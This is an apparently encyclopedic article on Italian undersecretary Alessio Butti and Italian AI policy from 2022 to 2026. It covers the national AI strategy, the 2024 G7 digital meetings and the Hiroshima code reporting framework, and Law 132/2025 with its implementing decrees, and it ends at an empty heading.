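# Alessio Butti and Italian AI policy, 2022–2026

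## Butti's office and the AI strategy for 2024–2026

Alessio Butti (born 1964) is an Italian senator from Brothers of Italy, the right-wing party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. Since October 2022 he has been undersecretary to the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the prime minister's office, with responsibility for technological innovation, including artificial intelligence. He sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, from 1992 to 1994 and from 1996 to 2006, in the Senate until 2013, and in the Chamber again from 2018 until he returned to the Senate in 2022. Parliamentary records partly confirm this history. The Senato della Repubblica's *Senators Previously Serving in the Chamber of Deputies* lists him, and an index of the Camera dei deputati places him in a Lombardy seat for the legislature elected in 2001. Before he joined the government, he focused on telecommunications.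 According to the trade news site Key4biz, in August 2022 he backed a single national broadband network inside TIM, the former telephone monopoly, provided that the state-controlled lender Cassa depositi e prestiti ran it.

### The office

Italian undersecretaries have no vote in cabinet and exercise powers delegated by a minister or, in Butti's case, by the prime minister. Meloni signed his delegation on 25 November 2022. The decree, published in Italy's official journal (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2022), covers broadband, cloud computing for the public sector, digital identity and a group of "emerging technologies" that includes AI, blockchain and quantum computing. It also gives Butti the prime minister's functions over the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition (CITD), which approves digital strategies. He may represent Italy in international forums on technology and set up expert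 committees.

Butti's office has a wide scope but a lower rank than before. In the previous government, under Mario Draghi, the same field had a minister, Vittorio Colao. The Meloni government's decree-law reorganising the ministries, *D.L. 11.11.2022 n.173* (2022), replaced "delegated minister" with "delegated authority" in the rules on digital transition. In a briefing by Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party objected to the disappearance of a ministry for innovation. Business24 reported that Butti, speaking at a telecoms industry conference, called Colao's target of gigabit connections for another 8.5 million homes a mistake.

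Butti works through the Department for Digital Transformation, the office within the Presidency that prepares and manages digital policy. He also exercises the prime minister's functions over the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which issues guidelines and technical rules for public bodies' digital services. He does not control the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), which is Italy's authority for the security of networks and information systems, drafts the national cybersecurity strategy, and decides which cloud services public bodies may use. His delegation provides only for "collaboration" with the cybersecurity authorities. The Garante, the data protection authority, is independent of the government.

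All these bodies operate under the EU AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The Act sets legal duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, puts heavy obligations on high-risk systems, and leaves most others with light duties or none. Each state must designate national authorities to supervise the market and to oversee the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

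Three other members of the government hold parts of AI policy:

- Adolfo Urso, the Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy, controls industrial policy and incentives for companies. Butti needs that ministry's agreement when he promotes technology among firms.
- Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary who acts as secretary to the cabinet, holds the delegation for the intelligence services and cybersecurity, which is ACN's field.
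- Alberto Barachini, another undersecretary at the Presidency, is in charge of publishing, copyright and the state's contracts with the public broadcaster and the news agencies.

### How the experts wrote the strategy

Italy already had an AI plan when Butti took office, a "strategic programme" for 2022–2024 that three ministries of the Draghi government had drawn up. On 6 July 2023 the CITD decided to revise it. On 13 October a prime ministerial decree created a coordination committee of experts to support Butti directly, according to a later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026). AgID provided the technical secretariat.

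Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and then president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, coordinated the committee. CNOS-FAP's *Dipartimento per la trasformazione digitale*, a catalogue entry for vocational trainers, lists among the other members the theologian Paolo Benanti, the computer scientist Rita Cucchiara and the technology communicator Marco Camisani Calzolari. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italian strategy for artificial intelligence* puts the committee's size at 14 experts, while the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note that draws on a 2024 survey, puts it at 13.

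A summary of the strategy, AgID's *Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), appeared in April 2024. Lusardi and Faranda read the summary as a guide to the AI bill that the government was about to present, in *Italy's AI Strategy for 2024-2026*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper. The full 38-page text followed on 22 July. Butti thanked the experts and, in AgID's announcement (2024), described their work as support for the government in preparing national legislation and policy. Butti's office commissioned and published the strategy, and Greco's committee wrote it. The OECD's policy database lists its public administration part as non-binding.

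The text was slightly out of date when it appeared. The 2026 decree records that the text was updated after the EU approved the AI Act, but the English edition still refers to "current versions of the regulation" and uses article numbers from the Commission's 2021 draft.

### The four areas

The English edition, AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* (2024), contains 24 actions in four areas, plus three "enabling" actions that serve all of them. The committee expected research to produce results in the medium to long term and wanted quick results in public administration and business.

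Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261 papers, and the FAIR foundation (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) was already using money from Italy's EU-financed recovery plan to link universities, public institutes and large companies. The expert committee proposed extending FAIR and bringing more firms into it. It also asked for an extraordinary hiring plan, because recovery money was funding many fixed-term research posts and the people in them would probably leave once it ran out. For comparison, it cited the €500 million that Germany had set aside in 2024 alone for 150 new AI professorships.

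The most ambitious research action concerns Italian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The English edition calls them "large molecule models", evidently an error for "large multimodal models". The experts accepted that Italy often could not match the spending of private laboratories abroad, so they aimed for models for specific domains, such as health or public administration. These models would have documented training data and protect authors' rights, and an ethics committee would oversee each project.

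In public administration, the committee mainly feared fragmentation, with every town hall buying its own incompatible system. It called for three sets of guidelines, on adopting AI, procuring it and developing it in-house. It also recommended a small number of nationwide projects. Some would help the public, such as by automatically filling in forms for essential services, and others would help officials check whether a draft decision complies with the law. The committee also wanted an AI department within the National School of Administration, with postgraduate courses for serving officials.

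Only 15% of small and medium-sized Italian companies had begun an AI pilot project in 2022, and Italy had 0.68 AI start-ups per million inhabitants, against 2.05 in France and 1.99 in Germany. The committee's central idea for business was a network of "facilitators", local organisations that would each cover one or more supply chains. A facilitator would assess how ready the firms were, identify a shared need, and have Italian IT companies build one solution for the whole chain, which each firm could then customise. Dedicated financing would pay for projects through loans, venture capital or vouchers. The committee also proposed help with the costs of complying with the AI Act, and easier access for small firms to "sandboxes", controlled settings for developing and testing AI systems before they go on the market.

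**Training.** Italy had the EU's lowest share of graduates in information and communication technology, 1.5%, and only 45.6% of its citizens had basic digital skills. The committee proposed training teachers first, then pupils. It wanted every university course, including those outside the sciences, to include some teaching on AI, and suggested that part of a university's public funding could depend on how many of its courses did so. It asked for at least 40 scholarships a year in each of the five linked doctorates that make up the national PhD programme in AI. It also proposed retraining for workers and managers, and a public information campaign on television, in newspapers and on billboards.

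### Money, the foundation and the measuring of progress

The strategy has no overall budget. The only euro amounts in AgID's text are German and British spending and the €57.57 million price of an existing contract for a national platform to support primary healthcare. The committee wrote that a fund would be necessary and that revenue from the strategy's actions might later contribute to it, but gave no amount.

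The OECD confirmed that the money is spread over separate initiatives, with no central budget, and listed the main ones. FAIR received €114.5 million. Eight competence centres, which advise companies on new technology, had €113.4 million until 2025. The AI bill, then before parliament, provided for up to €1 billion of equity investment in AI, cybersecurity and related sectors. The Transition 5.0 Plan was by far the largest item, with €4.41 billion over two years for digital innovation projects. The sum of these figures is not an AI budget, because Transition 5.0 also pays for robots, connected devices and other automation, and companies get the plan's tax credit only if the investment lowers energy consumption.

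In place of a budget line the committee proposed an institution, the Foundation for Artificial Intelligence, under the direct control of the Presidency of the Council. Its tasks would have been considerable:

- to manage the fund and coordinate the selection of projects by small firms and start-ups;
- to direct the facilitators;
- to keep a national registry of datasets and models, to which every publicly funded AI project would have to report;
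- to monitor the whole strategy and publish an annual report on it.

The experts chose to monitor whether actions reach their goals but not what they cost, reasoning that weighing costs would require value judgements outside the strategy. Each area has its own indicators. Those for training are the number of non-computing degree courses with AI content, the number of doctoral students in the field, and public awareness of AI, measured by survey. Those for business include adoption figures from Istat, the national statistics office, and the number of new AI companies. The foundation would also have run a Delphi panel, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds.

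The committee wrote that it had set a specific indicator and a target value for each action, but the published text does not include the targets. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether an action is on course.

### Risks in the strategy

The committee covered only the risks of carrying out an Italian strategy, and listed six. It left the dangers of AI in general largely to EU regulation and mentioned the Bletchley Declaration, in which the EU and 28 countries agreed in 2023 to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models.

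The first risk is "non-action", by which the experts mainly meant that Italy would buy finished systems from abroad and only build interfaces for them. Cultural homogenisation is a related risk, because most generative models come from other countries and reproduce those countries' ideas and values. The proposed remedy for both was domestic development, above all of systems that public bodies use. On work, the committee considered catastrophic long-term scenarios "probably not reliable" and thought it more plausible that new skills and occupations would replace old ones, so it relied on retraining. It feared that a badly directed programme would widen the digital divide between regions and between social groups. It also warned that the strategy could be ineffective, since AI moves so fast that even a careful plan may soon be obsolete.

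The experts also warned against national over-regulation, advising the government to help companies apply the AI Act through guidelines rather than add further rules on top of it. Parliament nevertheless passed a national AI law, Law 132/2025, a little over a year later.

Half of this list (inaction, over-regulation, ineffectiveness) concerns a state that does too little or acts clumsily. The text notes in general terms that badly managed AI could worsen inequality and even endanger democratic stability, and the research actions include work on deepfakes, disinformation and the detection of cyberattacks. But the list has no separate entry for the use of AI to cause mass harm or for the loss of human control over advanced systems. This is not surprising in a document meant to speed up adoption, but it means that the strategy offers little guidance on the most capable models.

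### What exists by December 2026

The strategy is easiest to trace in public administration. In June 2025 AgID published its first survey of AI in central administrations, which covers 120 projects. The committee had described such a survey as the first step towards more efficient offices. The 2026 update of the government's three-year plan for public-sector IT, available on the Docs Italia site, includes a practical tool on AI for public bodies.

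In the 2024/25 school year, the Ministry of Education began testing AI tools as virtual assistants for pupils and teachers in 15 schools in Calabria, Lazio, Lombardy and Tuscany, the OECD reported. The pilot is far smaller than the nationwide training campaign for teachers that the strategy describes. The cabinet still called training the enabling condition of the national strategy when it gave preliminary approval to a legislative decree on AI on 10 June 2026, according to ANCE's *Consiglio dei ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026).

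Research has grown too. FAIR has used open calls to bring in another 53 universities and 86 companies, most of them small. But only part of this growth counts as carrying out the strategy, because FAIR dates from 2023 and the recovery plan funds it. The EU makes its last payments from the fund behind that plan by the end of 2026, so the drop in funding that the committee foresaw is now close.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I) in Turin presented its first multi-year plan, covering the period to 2030, in February 2026 (AI4I, 2026). The committee listed the institute among the organisations with which the facilitators were to cooperate, separately from the proposed Foundation for Artificial Intelligence.

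The foundation was probably never created, and existing offices now do the work that the committee had reserved for it. According to the OECD, the Department for Digital Transformation is responsible for implementing and monitoring the strategy, through AgID. Law 132/2025 makes the same part of the Presidency responsible for updating it, in agreement with AgID and ACN. The decree with which Butti began the revision in 2026 doesn't mention a foundation, although the foundation's annual report and monitoring results would have been the obvious starting point. This is only indirect evidence that the foundation was never created, and a formal decision to drop the idea may exist.

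The government also departed from the committee's advice on supervision. The experts had recommended a specialised agency for the AI Act, independent of ACN. Under the national law, the two AI authorities are ACN and AgID.

The most relevant criticism of the funding comes from economists. *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a paper in a Bank of Italy series, examines what stops Italian companies from using AI and which public measures would help. It recommends a coherent strategy rather than poorly targeted subsidies, with support for specialised suppliers and investment in legal certainty, data sharing and access to computing centres. Greco's committee had proposed much of this two years earlier, through the facilitators and the registry, but the largest sum in the OECD's list went into a broad tax credit. Economists were still calling for a coherent strategy in July 2026,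 which suggests that the 2024 plans suffered less from their ideas than from the lack of a budget and a body to carry them out.

### The committee of 2026

Butti started the revision on 10 February 2026, when he wrote to Meloni that the strategy needed an update and asked her to suggest experts. Over the following weeks he requested nominees from the ministries for business, universities and defence. A decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri dated 6 May 2026, which Butti signed on the prime minister's behalf, set up a new committee to produce a strategy for 2026–2028.

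The committee has 13 members. Greco, by now rector of the University of Calabria, is again the coordinator, and Benanti and Camisani Calzolari also served on the earlier committee. The three ministries and the Presidency's legal department each have a representative, which fits the rule in Law 132/2025 that those ministers must be consulted on their own subjects, including systems with both civilian and military uses. Most of the others come from universities and research bodies, including Andrea Lenzi, president of the National Research Council. No member represents a company or a trade union, although the committee may hold hearings with both.

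Members receive no pay or expenses. They must sign a confidentiality agreement, and summaries of their meetings go only to the political authorities, so the public will learn little of the discussion before the result appears. Butti attended the first meeting in June. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* on 18 June, he said the aim was to turn the opportunities offered by the national law and the AI Act into concrete development, trust and responsible innovation.

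The law requires the CITD to approve a strategy at least every two years. The 2024 strategy became more than two years old in July 2026, about a month after the new committee first met. The government appears not to have published a successor by early December. The committee's mandate runs until 31 January 2027, and Butti can reactivate it after that date on his own initiative.

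## The G7 digital and technology meetings of 2024

The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy calls it an "informal forum" in *Industry, Tech and Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2024), so its texts create no legal duties. The presidency passes to another member each year. The country holding it chooses the themes, chairs the meetings and can ask international organisations for reports, but cannot compel the other members to act.

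Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024 and planned 20 ministerial meetings besides the leaders' summit in Apulia. Butti chaired the digital part and Urso the industrial part.

### What Italy inherited from Japan

The main AI project on the G7's agenda was the Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders launched under the Japanese presidency at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for two US research organisations, reports that ministers adopted the project's main texts that December. One is a set of guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and the other is a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on systems, and helping people to recognise AI-generated content.

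The code is voluntary. Japan handed the project to Italy on 22 January 2024, according to the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a think tank in Rome. At that point the G7 had no way to check whether companies followed the code, and designing a monitoring method became part of Butti's programme.

### Verona and Trento, March 2024

The first ministerial meeting covered two portfolios over two days. In Verona on 14 March, Urso chaired a session on AI and quantum technology in industry, semiconductor supply chains, undersea cables, satellites and digital development in poorer countries. In Trento on 15 March, Butti chaired a session on AI in the public sector, digital government and the Hiroshima process. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), adopted in Trento, names both men as co-chairs.

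Most of the declaration is general. The ministers supported "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and risk-based regulation, and they listed disinformation and threats to privacy, intellectual property and the environment as dangers. They said little about the most capable models beyond welcoming the British AI Safety Summit of 2023. The firmer commitments concern documents planned for later in the year. The ministers endorsed a report on AI in small firms and looked forward to a toolkt for public administrations, a compendium of digital services and a comparison of digital identity systems. They also promised to develop mechanisms for monitoring the Hiroshima code. The declaration mentions an AI hub for developing countries only as a proposal on which the Italian presidency was gathering ideas.

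In a statement published by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation in *G7* (2024), Butti said G7 members had met to "reaffirm the priority of developing and using AI in an ethical manner".

A second text from the same days is also called the "Trento Declaration". Italy, Canada and Japan signed it with Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle at a side event on the Hiroshima process, according to *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting in Cernobbio* (2024) by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation. The signatories committed to democratising access to technology. Four of the seven G7 countries did not sign, so it is not a G7 ministerial text.

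### Rome and Cernobbio, October 2024

In the autumn, the industry and digital ministers met separately. Urso chaired a meeting of industry and technology ministers in Rome on 10 October, and Butti chaired the digital ministers' meeting in Cernobbio, on Lake Como, on 15 October. The Italian cabinet had approved the national AI bill between the spring and autumn meetings.

The Cernobbio meeting was mainly for presenting the work the ministers had commissioned in March. In their joint statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), they welcomed the toolkit, the compendium and the digital identity study, and discussed a trial of the reporting system for the Hiroshima code. They aimed to advance that system by the end of the year and planned a "brand" to identify participating organisations, but promised no money or legislation.

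Two weeks earlier, Butti had called the meeting "a crucial opportunity to advance global cooperation in technology". On the day, he praised Italy's "concrete approach" and presented "new tools for the digital transformation of the public sector", according to Italy's Department for Digital Transformation in *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting's Joint Statement* (2024). "Concrete" is fair in that the documents arrived on time, but they are mostly surveys of what governments already do, and each government decides whether to use them.

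| Product | Who prepared it | Italian lead | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit for AI in the public sector | OECD and UNESCO | Butti | Cernobbio, October 2024 |
| Compendium of digital services and study of digital identity | OECD | Butti | Cernobbio, October 2024 |
| Reporting framework for the Hiroshima code | OECD | Butti | February 2025 |
| Report on AI in small firms | Urso's ministry and an Italian competence centre | Urso | Rome, October 2024 |
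| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Urso's ministry and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Urso | June 2025 |

### The toolkit and the work on public services

The *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), written by the OECD and UNESCO, is a guide for policymakers and senior officials. It draws on a 21-question survey that the Italian presidency sent to G7 members in April 2024. Butti signed the preface with the heads of the two organisations.

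It first compares national strategies, the bodies in charge and the safeguards. It then gives examples of AI in use, such as an Italian system that sorts certified email and an American one used against cheque fraud, and lists the obstacles governments reported, including procurement, missing skills and poor data. The last part follows a project through five stages: framing the problem, finding ideas, building a prototype, running a pilot and scaling up. It advises officials to start small, test, and monitor the system and involve its users throughout. The executive summary warns that in some areas privacy or discrimination risks may outweigh the benefits.

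The toolkit's evidence is weak because governments described their own policies, mostly by choosing from set answers. It therefore shows what governments intend better than it shows whether their systems work.

The OECD's *G7 Compendium of Digital Government Services* (2024) covers digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange, that many public services can rely on. It describes single logins, electronic identity cards, digital wallets, public registers, open data and notification services in the G7 countries and in Ukraine, which the G7 invited as a leader in the field. Little of it concerns AI. Italy compares well. About 37.5 million citizens had SPID, the national digital identity, and the state had issued some 43 million electronic identity cards. The British equivalent of SPID, still being introduced, had 1.7 million accounts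 in April 2024.

The accompanying study of digital identity looks for common ground in definitions, technical standards and "levels of assurance", meaning how certain it is that users are who they claim to be. Common ground would be a first step towards one country's services accepting another's digital identities. The ministers in Cernobbio asked the OECD to extend the study to countries outside the G7 and to report back.

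### AI in small firms

*G7 Report on Driving Factors and Challenges of AI Adoption and Development* (Spallone and Bandiera, 2024) concentrates on manufacturing, where it describes small firms as particularly disadvantaged. Small firms lack computing power, digital skills and money to invest, and many would need to digitise their operations before AI could be useful to them.

The report gives five recommendations to company leaders and six to governments. Firms should train staff, put their data in order and then apply AI where they expect the highest return. Buying a finished system is cheaper and less risky than building one but may tie the firm to its supplier, so the report suggests building on open-source models as a compromise. Governments should provide affordable computing power, support training, promote common technical standards and encourage cooperation along supply chains. The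 last recommendation resembles the "facilitators" in Italy's AI strategy.

The G7 continued this work under the next presidency. In Montréal in December 2025, the G7 (2025) issued a statement on an "SME AI Adoption Blueprint" of practical actions for small and medium-sized firms. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), reports that fewer than 10% of small Italian companies used AI, compared with 16.9% in Germany.

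### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

The AI Hub connects African AI companies with computing power, investors and partners in Italy and other G7 countries. It is part of the Mattei Plan, the Meloni government's programme for cooperation with Africa, and focuses on agriculture, health, infrastructure, education, water and energy. At the Rome meeting, the presidency reported only "significant progress" on the hub's design, according to the chair's summary (G7, 2024). Urso launched the hub in Rome on 20 June 2025, and UNDP (2025) announced 25 partnerships.

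The hub's clearest result so far is access to computing power. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) records that the hub and Cineca, the Italian supercomputing consortium, announced 1.5 million hours of graphics processor time for 130 African innovators at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. That averages about 11,500 hours each, or one processor running continuously for 16 months. This is enough to adapt an existing model to a local language, but far too little to train a large one from scratch. The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* reported that the hub's computing programme chose 120 ventures from more than 300 applicants.

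One of the participants, Crane AI Labs, has processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, on Cineca's Leonardo supercomputer. In June 2026 African companies signed seven more partnerships in Bologna, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). The partnerships include scientific tests of a system that detects crop diseases.

The largest plan, the "AI 10 Billion Initiative", is the least certain. It aims to raise up to $10 billion and create up to 45 million jobs in Africa by 2035, but in February the partners were only starting to design it. Most of the evidence on the hub comes from UNDP, which runs it with Urso's ministry. The evidence covers agreements and computing hours rather than effects on farmers or patients. Butti has no formal role in the hub.

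### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

Of the products on Butti's side, the reporting framework has lasted best. Under the Italian presidency, the OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries from 19 July to 6 September 2024. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025, five weeks after the presidency ended. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* credits the Japanese and Italian presidencies.

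Organisations answered 39 questions in seven areas, from risk assessment and information security to research on AI safety, and the OECD published the answers. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists reports from the large developers Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, ranging from 10 pages (Anthropic) to 60 (Microsoft). By late November 2025 the OECD had 24 reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. The country count in Bogen and colleagues shows none from Italy, France or the United Kingdom.

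The OECD launched a simpler second version in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside the digital ministers' meeting of the French presidency. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and it covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google and Anthropic are not on the list published by the OECD (2026).

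According to OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 reports arrived between June and September 2026, so at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged had not yet reported. The new questions produce useful detail. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reporting organisations that build or deploy agents have specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach.

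Later presidencies have therefore maintained the framework, although the OECD carries out most of the work. According to the British government's summary of the G7 (2026) text, the French presidency's declaration covers AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and the protection of children online.

### What voluntary texts can achieve

The case for a voluntary code is partly practical. G7 members regulate AI in different ways, and the ministers in Trento accepted that their policy instruments "may vary". All seven members, including the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, could agree on a code without legal force. Industry prefers this approach. In Cernobbio, Tech7, a group of technology business associations, called for "pro innovation and risk based" rules and international collaboration (Tech7, 2024).

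Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They concluded that preparing a report also helps a company internally, for example by making departments coordinate, and that customers and competitors can learn from the published report.

One objection to the framework is that reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies the substance of the answers. The OECD secretariat checks only that a report is complete and that its links work, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). A company that leaves out an embarrassing incident faces no penalty under the framework.

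The first reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. The tick-box questions in the second version should make comparison easier, but the answers still come from the companies themselves.

The reporting framework falls short of the ministers' March 2024 request for mechanisms that would show the code's "impact and effectiveness". The reports are companies' own accounts of what they do. Without an independent check or a comparable record from before the code existed, readers cannot tell from them whether it changed anything. The framework is a weak form of monitoring, but it is still a useful source of public information, especially about developers in countries with few disclosure rules.

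The objection matters less in Italy, because the EU AI Act already imposes binding duties. The Act and the Hiroshima code overlap, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents them as complementary. But the OECD also states that reporting under the code does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so an Italian company that reports must still meet all its obligations under the Act.

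## The national AI law and its decrees, 2024–2026

Law 132/2025 supplements the EU AI Act, which takes precedence over Italian law. Parliament could not alter the Act's rules for companies, but it could choose the authorities that enforce them, create criminal offences, and regulate how doctors, judges, employers and others use AI. It left much of the detail to the government, which issued two decrees in autumn 2026.

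### From the cabinet to the final vote

The cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024. Prime Minister Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented it to the Senate on 20 May, and the record printed with the law in the Gazzetta Ufficiale lists only them as proposers. Butti had a less formal part in the bill, which covered his field and drew on the work of his expert committee.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025 by 85 votes to 42. The Chamber amended it and approved it on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions, according to Deputati PD's *DDL sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by the Democratic Party, which voted against. Because both chambers must approve the same text, the bill returned to the Senate, which accepted the amended version on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions. The law came into force on 10 October.

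In November 2024 the European Commission had asked for the draft's definitions to match the AI Act and warned against overlapping national rules, for example on labelling AI-generated content. It also reminded Italy that some supervisory authorities must be highly independent. Parliament largely followed the advice on overlap. It dropped the labelling rules, adopted the Act's definitions and added a clause under which the law creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. It did not change the choice of authorities.

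The final law gives Butti's office several tasks besides the AI strategy. The head of his department sits on a coordination committee with the directors of AgID and ACN. Butti belongs to a committee of ministers that coordinates publicly funded bodies working on digital innovation. The health minister needs Butti's agreement to regulate AI tools that support the electronic health record.

### The dispute over data localisation

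The text the Senate passed in March 2025 required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, except in military operations abroad. The stated purpose was to protect national sovereignty and citizens' sensitive data. The Chamber deleted the requirement, and the Democratic Party listed the security of sensitive data among the bill's three main gaps.

Article 5 of the final law contains a weaker rule. It allows, but does not require, public bodies' purchasing platforms to favour AI suppliers that keep and process "strategic" data in Italian data centres and also have backup facilities in Italy. Buyers must still respect competition law and treat suppliers without discrimination.

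The deleted rule would have excluded services hosted elsewhere in the EU, and EU law allows governments to require local storage of non-personal data only on grounds of public security. It would also have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because a foreign company can run a data centre in Milan and remain subject to the laws of its home country. But the final text guarantees very little, because a ministry can ignore the preference without breaking any rule.

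### What the law provides

The law's general principles include human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination, data protection and cybersecurity. AI must not interfere unlawfully with democratic debate. The law exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces and some police work for national security, although they must still respect constitutional rights.

In health care, AI may support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the doctor always makes the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. The law also lets public and non-profit bodies, and companies that join their projects, reuse health data for research without new consent once they have removed direct identifiers. They must notify the Garante and may begin after 30 days unless it blocks them.

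In court, too, AI may support decisions but not make them. Only a judge may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and issue rulings. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the justice ministry must authorise any use of AI in the ordinary courts. In *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, an article in the legal journal *Questione Giustizia*, Benedetta Galgani (2026) describes a transitional phase with deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply these rules.

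Employers must tell workers about their use of AI in the cases listed in existing employment law, and the law creates an observatory at the labour ministry to track AI's effects on jobs. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own intellectual work, and must tell clients in plain language which systems they use. Public officials remain solely responsible for decisions prepared with the help of AI.

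Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI and to have related data processed. Those aged 14 to 17 may consent to the data processing themselves if the information is easy to find and understand. The article sets no method for checking a user's age, so its effect depends heavily on whether and how services do so.

On copyright, the law protects works made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. This excludes a picture that a system produces with no real human contribution, though courts will have to decide how much contribution is enough. Developers may extract text and data from works they can lawfully access, within the existing exceptions in Italian copyright law.

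The criminal provisions apply directly to individuals. Under a new article of the criminal code, 612-quater, anyone who causes harm by spreading deceptive deepfakes faces one to five years in prison. Using AI can also increase the sentence for any other crime if it makes the crime more insidious, hinders the victim's defence or worsens the consequences. Market manipulation with AI carries a sentence of two to seven years.

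These offences are the law's clearest addition to the AI Act. The Act regulates those who develop, sell or professionally use AI systems, so it requires professional users to disclose deepfakes but does not cover someone who makes one for private purposes. The law's rules on minors, professionals and courts also add to the Act, although several mostly restate principles from it or from data protection law.

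### How parliament delegated the rest

Parliament gave the government 12 months to write legislative decrees, and it set criteria for their content. Article 24 required the government to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, including rules on penalties, training, police use of AI and the authorities' powers. A second mandate in the same article, on the unlawful making and use of AI systems, required the government to create offences for failing to adopt safety measures and to help injured people prove their claims. The prime minister and the justice minister had to propose the decrees under this second mandate, in agreement with the interior minister. Parliamentary committees could give opinions, but after 60 days the government could proceed without them.

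The cabinet gave both drafts preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. It split them by subject, putting police use of AI in the same decree as criminal and civil liability. The liability rules were meant to protect people through both punishment and compensation, according to the explanatory report on the draft, Governo italiano's *Relazione illustrativa atto del Governo n. 418* (2026).

### Decree 160: police, crime and damages

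Legislative Decree 160/2026 has 22 articles and has applied since 30 September. Its most disputed part concerns remote biometric identification, in which software compares faces on camera with stored images. The software converts each face into a series of numbers, scores how closely two series match, and lists candidates with their scores, so it can suggest the wrong person.

Police may identify people in real time in public places to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), written before the final text was published, gave these as the only two cases. *IA*, from the legal site Studio Cataldi, written after the final text was published, also listed searches for fugitives and people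 suspected of certain serious crimes.

The authorisation procedure, as Il Post described it in August, has these steps:

1. A police chief sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor.
2. The prosecutor decides how, when and for how long the police may use the system.
3. In urgent cases the police may start at once after informing the prosecutor, even orally. They must request authorisation within 24 hours, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide.
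4. Without authorisation, the police must stop and delete the data.

The police may compare faces only with a database built for that operation, which they must delete when the authorisation ends. They may not build databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the web.

Different rules apply to recordings. At stadiums, demonstrations and other places with particular security needs, organisers or police may keep images for seven days and link faces to the identity data on tickets. Facial recognition may start only after a crime, to confirm the identity of someone already suspected.

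The criminal part adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code. It applies when someone fails to adopt the security or human oversight measures required for a high-risk system and so endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to national security. Unlawfully altering such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten where national security is at stake, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Companies can also face penalties for the new offence.

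A person harmed by an AI system normally has to show that someone broke a duty and that the breach caused the harm, but the company holds the technical records. The civil part of the decree therefore allows a court to order access to documents on risk management and human oversight, and to draw conclusions from a refusal to hand them over. It also presumes that the breach caused the harm. The claimant must still establish the breach and the harm, so companies are not liable for every bad result. Claimants may sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the insurer.

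### Decree 179: supervision, training and work

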